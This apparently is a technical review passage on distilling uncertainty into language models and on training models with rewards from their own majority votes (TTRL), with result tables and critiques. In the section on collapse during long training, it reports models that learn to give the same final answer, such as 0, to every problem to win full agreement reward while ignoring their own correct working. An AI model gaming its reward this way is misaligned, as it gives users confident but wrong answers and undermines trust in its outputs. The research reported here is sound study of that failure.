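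The NLL figures are doubtful. A wrong answer given with 100% confidence would have an infinite NLL, so Zhao and colleagues add a tiny constant to each probability. The constant must be about 10⁻⁸, because each wrong answer then adds 18.4 nats, and an error rate of 16.4% gives the 3.02 in the table. The student has no correct candidate on 20.2% of the MATH-500 problems. Those problems alone should give it an NLL of 3.72, yet the published figure is 2.47. Perhaps the scoring counted the probability the student placed on "others" as correct whenever all its candidates were wrong. Otherwise, its NLL would be worse than that of an ordinary answer.

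A single pass here means a single response, and the model still runs once per token. The student's response is 34% longer than an ordinary answer on MATH-500 and 17% shorter on AIME, even though it contains several solutions. It is this short partly because a GPT model shortened the traces before training. Each candidate has only about 340 tokens on MATH-500 and 640 on AIME, which may also explain some of the lost accuracy. Judging by the length of the three samples, 100 samples would still take roughly 70 times as many tokens as the student's response on MATH-500 and 130 times as many on AIME.

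The student beats stated probabilities by a wide margin on every measure except length, but that baseline was untrained and performs worst with the smaller model. With Qwen3-8B, the student included a correct candidate on 82.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 78.2% for stated probabilities, and its ECE was 8.1% rather than 20.2%. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same vote shares to write its probabilities as text, which Zhao and colleagues describe but do not test.

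The method also cannot help with questions the original model never answers correctly, because the training text contains no trace that leads to the right answer.

### Confidence stated in words

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, to state its confidence. Before this training, the model stated near-total confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, counted the correct ones, and converted the count into a percentage between 5% and 95%. Cacioli then trained the model on its most frequent answer to each question, followed by that percentage.

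On new questions, the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones rose from 55.4% to 77.4%. A control model trained on shuffled percentages scored 50.1%. The entropy of the original model's first token, which also takes only one run, scored 70.1%.

Cacioli compares the 77.4% with 99.9% for the ten samples and puts the loss from distillation at about 22.5%. But the 99.9% comes from counting how many of the ten samples were correct, which requires knowing the answer. The loss compared with vote shares, which don't require an answer key, is therefore unknown and probably smaller.

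The trained model gave almost only two confidence values, 5% and 95%. Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, so it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but exaggerated the difference. Most of this comes from the training data, because the original model got 48% of the questions right in all ten samples and 36% wrong in all ten, which left few examples in between.

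The method worked only when the training data included low targets. In Cacioli's preregistered version, the model trained only on questions where its most frequent answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 50.9%. The successful version came afterward and still needs replication. Accuracy dropped from 57.2% to about 50% in both versions, so wrong answers in the training text cannot be the only cause.

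A linear classifier that read the original model's internal state reached an AUROC of up to 83.7%, higher than the trained model achieved in words. This result favors designs like Zhao and colleagues', in which a separate module reads the internal state.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* trains a small student network that, once trained, needs no written answer, only the language model's internal state at the end of the question. The student learns from 32 sampled answers per training question to predict a distribution over the meanings of possible answers, each represented as a point in space. The entropy of this distribution detected wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 70.8%, compared with 69.9% for the spread of the 32 samples. On a set of exam questions, the entropy scored 62.3% and the spread scored 64.7%.

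Distillation therefore lost little, but the teacher was not the best available. Another method, which groups sampled answers by meaning before computing entropy, reached 80.4% on the trivia questions. The student also gives the user no candidate answers to choose from, while the longer responses of Zhao and colleagues include them.

### Averages over sampled weights

For questions with a fixed list of answers, Zhao and colleagues use a different teacher. They add an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a frozen Llama-3.1-8B and train it with BLoB, which learns a normal distribution over the adapter's weights instead of one value for each. The teacher draws 100 sets of weights from this distribution and averages their predictions, and the student learns to match the average. Copying the teacher from the first step made training unstable, so the student's target moves gradually from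 the true labels to the teacher's probabilities over the first 1,000 of 10,000 steps.

The table gives averages over six sets of commonsense questions. It also gives averages over four sets of science questions from other sources, used to test models trained on one of the six commonsense sets. The single model is an ordinary adapter with fixed weights.

| | Single model | Teacher, ten draws | Student |
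|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source: accuracy | 85.1% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| Familiar source: ECE | 12.1% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Familiar source: NLL | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Other sources: accuracy | 64.1% | 63.6% | 60.6% |
| Other sources: ECE | 24.0% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Other sources: NLL | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

On familiar sources, the student kept all of the improvement in ECE and NLL with a single pass. The comparison favored the student, which learned from 100 draws while the teacher used only ten in the test, and which also trained on paraphrased questions for four of the six datasets. On unfamiliar sources, it kept 96% of the improvement in ECE but was about 3 points less accurate than the teacher. Because this is mean distillation, the student's output cannot show how much predictions varied across the sampled weights.

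Nemani and colleagues compared such a student, which they call a softmax student, with a Dirichlet student. They used the ensemble of differently worded prompts as a teacher, and also a teacher that draws 10,000 sets of adapter weights.

| | Accuracy: teacher | Softmax | Dirichlet | ECE: teacher | Softmax | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts: Amazon reviews | 95.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
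| Prompts: film reviews | 95.5% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Prompts: YouTube comments | 87.5% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| Prompts: Yahoo questions | 59.3% | 60.9% | 61.0% | 19.4% | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| Weights: Amazon reviews | 97.3% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Weights: film reviews | 96.1% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Weights: YouTube comments | 93.2% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
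| Weights: Yahoo questions | 71.7% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

Both students were about as accurate as their teachers, and sometimes more so. Nemani and colleagues say that a student cannot learn to outperform its teacher from the teacher alone. They attribute the gains to early stopping, which uses the true labels to choose when to end training, and to the regularizing effect of the Dirichlet.

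The Dirichlet student's ECE of 9.7% on YouTube comments probably reflects too little confidence. Every parameter of its Dirichlet is above 1, and their sum ranged from 2 to 12 on this dataset. With two classes, the top probability can be at most 11/12 (92%) when the sum is 12 and 5/6 (83%) when it is 6, but the student was right 90% of the time.

For the students of the prompt ensemble, Nemani and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty separates Amazon reviews, the training source, from the other three sources. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

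| | Teacher: total | Teacher: knowledge | Softmax: total | Dirichlet: total | Dirichlet: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40 | 47 | 45 | 82 | 82 |
| YouTube comments | 86 | 89 | 92 | 96 | 90 |
| Yahoo questions | 90 | 92 | 83 | 100 | 95 |

The Dirichlet student detected unfamiliar text best, but not by copying its teacher's disagreement. On YouTube comments, its average knowledge uncertainty was 0.03 nats, compared with the teacher's 0.08, while its data uncertainty was 0.57 nats, compared with 0.17. It detected these unfamiliar comments well even though it attributed nearly all of its uncertainty to noise in the data. The perfect score on Yahoo questions means little, because they have ten possible labels instead of two, which allows much higher entropy.

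With the other teacher, Nemani and colleagues also tried fixing the sum of the Dirichlet's parameters at the same value for every input. This reduced the ECE from 1.9% to 0.3% on film reviews and from 2.1% to 1.8% on YouTube comments, in single runs. Evidently, a student can be well calibrated without indicating on which inputs its teacher's samples disagreed.

### One sampled response per prompt

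Most distillation of language models is simpler. The teacher generates one response to each prompt, and the student trains on it. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) studied what happens to the variety in the teacher's possible responses.

Suppose a teacher answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and ten students each train on one sampled response. About six students train on A and four on B. If every student fits its response perfectly, each has zero entropy, but their average prediction is still roughly (0.6, 0.4), which has an entropy of 0.673 nats. The teacher's variety has become disagreement between students, so a single student shows none of it. Real students fit less perfectly and can pick up some of the missing variety from similar prompts.

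The experiments were small. The teacher was GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on biomedical questions, and the ten students were copies of the even smaller DistilGPT2. The students' responses varied noticeably less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei also prove that this happens on average whenever the students' pooled responses have no more entropy than the teacher's. They checked this condition at six teacher temperatures, using the spread of the responses' meanings as a stand-in for entropy, and it held for at least 99.96% of prompts.

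When Cui and Pei made small random changes to DistilGPT2's starting weights but kept the teacher's responses the same, the trained students became less similar to the teacher and to each other. Comparable changes hardly affected small networks that predict house prices. The teacher's text evidently constrains a language model too weakly to overcome differences in its starting weights.

Twenty students with identical starting weights and identical teacher responses varied slightly more than the teacher did, which does not fit the narrowing Cui and Pei describe. They explain that the teacher's responses were fixed in this test and so had no entropy. But each student trains on one response per prompt in either test, and its own variety cannot depend on what the other students saw. The narrowing may therefore be less general than they suggest.

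Their classifiers give clearer evidence of lost uncertainty. In one test, a student learned to predict forest types from its teacher's top label alone. It was about as accurate as the teacher (71.7% against 71.8%), but its average entropy was 0.408 nats, compared with the teacher's 0.800. Both averages are accurate to within about 0.003 nats. Cui and Pei do not count the difference as significant because the two ranges overlap, but those ranges show how much entropy varies across the 10,000 test examples, not the error in the averages. On a small set of handwritten digits, the student's entropy stayed close to the teacher's.

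### Averaging and variance-weighting

Cui and Pei propose two corrections that both sample k responses per prompt. One of them, averaging, trains the student on the mean response, which divides the variance of the noise by k. In linear regression, the variance between students is also divided by k.

Variance-weighting also uses the student's own predictions. If $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ are the average outputs of teacher and student, and $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$ their variances, the target is

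$$\hat y=w\,\mu_T+(1-w)\,\mu_S,\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_S^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2}$$

With a teacher variance of 4 and a student variance of 1, the teacher gets a weight of 0.2. For single responses, the target then has a variance of 0.8, lower than either model's. But a student that is consistently wrong can also have low variance, and it would then get most of the weight despite its error.

Both corrections treat the teacher's variation as noise around a correct value. That makes sense for noisy predictions of a house price, but not for the 20 answers to the math problem. Their mean is 14.15, which none of the traces gave as an answer.

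For language models, Cui and Pei add a third option, training the student on all k responses separately. They do not explain how they average texts. The table compares students trained on one and on five responses. The variety of a student's answers differs from prompt to prompt, and the last row shows how much of that variation the teacher's variety explains (R²). That row also includes a student fine-tuned on the human answers without a teacher.

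| | No teacher | One response | Five, separately | Five, averaging | Five, variance-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the correct answer | not given | 0.319 | 0.353 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| Variance between students | not given | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| R² with the teacher's variety | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.138 | 0.144 | 0.152 |

Using five of the teacher's responses instead of one improved the students' answers, and simply training on all five gave about three quarters of that gain. The differences between students did not shrink, although reducing them was one of the aims. R² doubled, but only to the level of the student that had no teacher. Sampling more responses reversed the damage from training on a single one but taught the students nothing more about which prompts made the teacher's answers vary.

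## Language models trained on their own majority votes

A language model can also learn from only the winning answer of a vote. This training target lacks the vote shares that Zhao and colleagues trained their student to output, but producing it requires no answer key. The student is usually the same model that generated the answers, so this is a kind of self-distillation.

### Fine-tuning on traces that agree with the vote

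In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) sampled 32 reasoning traces per training question from PaLM-540B, then fine-tuned the model on every trace that ended in the question's most frequent answer. They did this separately for six datasets: math problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with numbers (DROP), science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA), and two sets that ask whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI). The table shows test accuracy. The retained share compares the trained model's single answer with the original model's vote.

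| | Single answer before | Vote before | Single answer after | Vote after | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% | 73.5% | 82.1% | 95% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 78.2% | 76.2% | 83.0% | 74% |
| ARC | 85.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 89% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 90.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% | 183% |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9% | 64.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% | 114% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 63.4% | 67.3% | 67.9% | 239% |

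On three datasets, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Voting still helped after training, but less than before. On GSM8K, for example, it added 8.6 points instead of 17.9. The best sampling temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.2, which Huang and colleagues attribute to lower entropy in the trained model's outputs.

Keeping all the agreeing traces gives close votes less weight, because a question whose winning answer got 8 votes contributes 8 traces, while one with 30 votes contributes 30. On the GSM8K training questions, wrong winners tended to have fewer votes, so they added relatively little noise. Single-answer accuracy on GSM8K was 73.5% when the training text included the reasoning and 61.6% when it contained only final answers.

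Training smaller students on the same traces also raised their accuracy on GSM8K, from 5.0% to 33.4% for an 8-billion-parameter PaLM and from 29.7% to 57.4% for a 62-billion-parameter one.

### Rewarding agreement with the vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, repeats the vote throughout training. It works directly on the unlabeled test problems, in four steps:

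1. Sample 64 responses to a problem from the current model.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label.
3. Give each of 32 of these responses a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model so that responses with an above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely.

If 12 of the 32 responses match the voted answer, the average reward is 0.375, so the matching responses score 0.625 above average and the others 0.375 below. The next vote on the problem uses the updated model, so the teacher changes along with the student.

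The table gives single-answer accuracy before and after training. AMC contains problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
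| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The trained models clearly exceeded the original vote. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 66.4% of MATH-500 right when voting over 64 samples. After training, its single answers were right 83.4% of the time, a retained share of 186%, and its vote reached 85.2%. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose almost as fast as when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the correct answers.

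Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish an answer rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average response of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the original model may often have been cut off before it finished. Wilson and colleagues also point out that Qwen models are known to improve with rewards unrelated to correctness. The Llama model's smaller gains are perhaps a better guide to what the votes contribute.

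### Two voting examples

Suppose that training affects each problem separately, and that each update doubles the odds of the winning answer against all the others.

On the first problem, the model gives the correct answer in 40% of its samples and each of three wrong answers in 20%. A vote over 64 samples picks the correct answer about 96% of the time. On the second problem, the model gives the correct answer in 35% of its samples, one wrong answer in 45%, and various other answers in the remaining 20%. A vote over 64 samples picks the 45% answer about 80% of the time.

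The table assumes that the most likely answer wins every vote. The last row is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten samples is right.

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First problem: correct answer | 40% | 57% | 84% | 96% |
| Second problem: correct answer | 35% | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| Second problem: popular wrong answer | 45% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Second problem: pass@10 | 99% | 94% | 59% | 21% |

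Average single-answer accuracy over the two problems rises from 37.5% to 49%, so the model would score higher on a benchmark. But it has almost lost the ability to solve the second problem, even with ten attempts and someone to check them.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the general result for a single problem: rewarding the most likely answer drives its probability toward 1, whether or not it is correct. More samples cannot prevent this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyze problems with two possible answers. If each of m samples is correct with probability ½ − γ, the vote is wrong with a probability of at least

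$$1-e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

With a 40% chance of a correct sample and 201 samples, the vote is wrong at least 98% of the time.

### How a model can beat its own vote

In this simplified picture, unlimited training would make single answers as accurate as the original vote, but no better. On the two problems above, the limit is 50%. The results on MATH-500 therefore need another explanation.

Zuo and colleagues suggest that many rewards are right even when the label is wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially gave the correct label for only 37% of problems, but 92% of the rewards matched those the correct labels would have given. The model's wrong answers varied widely, and most differed from the wrong label too, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

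This argument is weaker than the 92% suggests. Suppose a wrong answer wins the vote with 17% of the samples, while the correct answer has 5%. The rewards are right for the other 78%, which are also wrong and get 0. But the winning wrong answer gets a reward of 1 and the correct answer gets 0, so an update on this problem alone would still push the model toward the wrong answer.

A second suggestion is that the labels improve as the model does, because each vote uses the current model. This is true on average, but it doesn't explain how the model first improves on a problem where its vote is wrong. For that to happen, something it learned on other problems has to carry over.

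All problems in a batch update the same weights. Wilson and colleagues found that with 64 to 128 problems per batch, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update made correct responses more likely on 82% of those problems.

The effect of errors in the votes depends on whether errors from different problems push the update in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues compared the expected update from votes with the expected update from correct answers, using the cosine between them, which is 1 when they have the same direction. For all five models they tested, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error. They then corrupted the correct rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random left the cosine at about 1. Flipping 20% by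 the same rule for every problem, penalizing long correct responses and rewarding short incorrect ones, lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% by that rule lowered it to −0.13, so the update would have moved the model away from the right direction.

Training also improved the model's majority vote on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the original Qwen3-4B-Base's majority vote was wrong on 66. After 20 updates, the vote was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as resampling the original model would have corrected by chance.

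Training on correct answers still helped the model more. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes and to 84.5% after training on correct answers. TTRL had a much larger effect on the vote, but Zuo and colleagues used a different model and trained it repeatedly on the test problems.

### Collapse during long training

When a model is rewarded for matching its own majority vote, the easiest way to get a perfect reward is to give the same answer to every problem. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 17,398 competition problems with 32 samples per problem. The model's accuracy on other tests roughly doubled over the first 400 to 600 steps, reaching about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved. Then accuracy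 fell sharply while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of vote training on science problems. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because all the other samples also ended in 0. At least in these two cases, the model had kept the relevant knowledge but no longer used it to answer.

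He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared several methods that derive rewards from the agreement among a model's own answers or from its confidence. Every method improved the model at first and later made it worse. The timing of the decline depended mainly on the original model, not on the details of the method.

The results on cancelling errors suggest why early success does not last. Once a model tends to answer 0 to every problem, larger batches cannot average out the error, because all the problems share it. Wilson and colleagues also found that the errors of nine successive updates accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. Their runs were too short to show whether this leads to collapse.

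Shafayat et al. saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all samples for a problem agree, every response gets the same reward and the update is zero. A small dataset therefore soon stops changing the model, while a large one keeps supplying new problems on which the model can raise its reward by making its answers more uniform. He et al. also found that small datasets were safe from collapse, even when all the initial votes were wrong.

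Wang and colleagues applied TTRL to five models on six benchmarks and scored each model at the end of training instead of at its best point. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 cases and fell in four, and training collapsed in the other three. Two of the collapses occurred on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with models that had initially answered less than 1% correctly. The largest measured decline was on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

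### Overconfidence and rare correct answers

Vote training makes the vote share a less reliable measure of confidence well before any collapse. Wilson and colleagues measured the gap between the average share of samples that agree with the majority vote and the average share that are correct. The two shares are equal on problems where the vote is right, so any gap comes from problems where a wrong answer wins. The gap grew from 9 to 15 points during vote training but stayed at 9 to 10 points when the model trained on correct answers.

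Longer training can remove the disagreement almost completely. In the AIME 2024 experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, the model ended up giving a single answer to nearly every problem. Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on the same problems and reached 40.2% accuracy. If their model became equally uniform, its vote shares would overstate its accuracy by about 60 percentage points. A user could no longer tell which answers to distrust by sampling several.

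There is less evidence on the loss of rare correct answers. The second voting example shows that it can happen, and *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection, that a vote discards correct answers that appear in only a minority of samples. But Wilson and colleagues directly compared training on votes with training on correct answers and found no extra loss from votes. On the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, the chance that at least one of 64 samples was right was 86.2% after ten steps of training on votes and 85.5% after ten steps of training on correct answers, a difference of about one problem.

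Ten steps is very little training, however, and without a figure for the original model, both kinds of training may have reduced the chance. The gain from vote training also shrank as the number of samples grew. After 20 steps, it was 23.7 points for a single answer on MATH-500 and 2.6 points for a vote over 64 samples. The model therefore mostly learned to give in one attempt the answers it could already reach by voting.

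### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their training problems, with correct answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so this small labeled set was enough to decide when to stop.

They also tried taking all the labels from the original model's votes, so that the student could not influence its teacher. Training became stable and reached about the same accuracy. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the original model were almost as accurate as current votes but produced much less of the update that correct answers would give. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but reduce how much the student learns.

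A third option is to train only on easy problems. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the one-third of problems with the highest vote shares, the model kept improving over three passes through the data and did about as well as one trained with correct answers on the full set. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) likewise accepts a winning answer only if its lead is strong, and adds negative labels for answers that are probably wrong. Both approaches filter out close votes, but they still accept wrong answers that win by a large majority.

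*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares votes on a question with votes on a reworded version of it. With three Qwen models, the accuracy of the vote fell sharply under plain vote training but stayed stable with this method. Wang and colleagues had less success with a similar method, Co-Reward, which collapsed in three of their 30 cases, as often as TTRL did.

Their own method trains on pairs of responses, one with the winning answer and one without. When the vote is close, it gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the desired order, which makes the update smaller. It also stores the responses to any problem on which all samples once agreed, and returns to them if a later vote contradicts them. With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 39.5% to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions instead of falling to 10.9%.

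Wang and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 cases, but in two of these every method collapsed. Both parts of the method seem to help. Removing the adjustment for close votes lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on AMC from 45.8% to 42.0%, and removing the stored responses lowered a Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation* proposes rewarding answers according to the whole distribution of votes. The simplest version of this may not improve on the ordinary majority vote. Wilson and colleagues tested a reward that is, on average, proportional to an answer's vote share. Its expected update had a cosine of 0.961 with the update from correct answers, compared with 0.997 for the ordinary vote. A proportional reward favors popular answers on every problem, so its errors on different problems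 point partly in the same direction.

None of these methods can recognize a wrong majority, because they use only the model's own answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore checks answers with external tools before counting the votes. He et al. based rewards on checking solutions, which is often easier than producing them. They found that this gave steady improvement without the usual collapse, though they call the evidence preliminary.

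### When the vote is a poor teacher

Vote training assumes that the vote is better than a single answer. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B, each at full precision and compressed to 4 bits. They compared a vote over five samples with the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next token. Each test used 200 problems.

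| | Greedy answer | Vote | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: Qwen | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| GSM8K: Qwen, 4-bit | 20.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K: Gemma | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K: Gemma, 4-bit | 15.0% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| MATH-500: Qwen | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| MATH-500: Qwen, 4-bit | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| MATH-500: Gemma | 22.5% | 28.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% |
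| MATH-500: Gemma, 4-bit | 10.0% | 12.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The vote did better in seven of the eight tests, but often it corrected only slightly more answers than it spoiled. In the exception, it corrected 8 wrong answers and replaced 14 correct ones with wrong ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so this is not strong evidence that voting makes that model worse. However, more than 90% of the winning answers in that test were wrong, so the vote can be a very poor label.

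These votes were usually close. The full-precision Qwen model gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, and on 72% of problems the winning answer had at most two votes. Close votes accounted for 80% to 90% of the cases in which voting replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one. In 42% to 67% of those cases, at least one of the five samples was correct. Yang and colleagues did not train on the votes, but TTRL would have given those correct samples a reward of 0.
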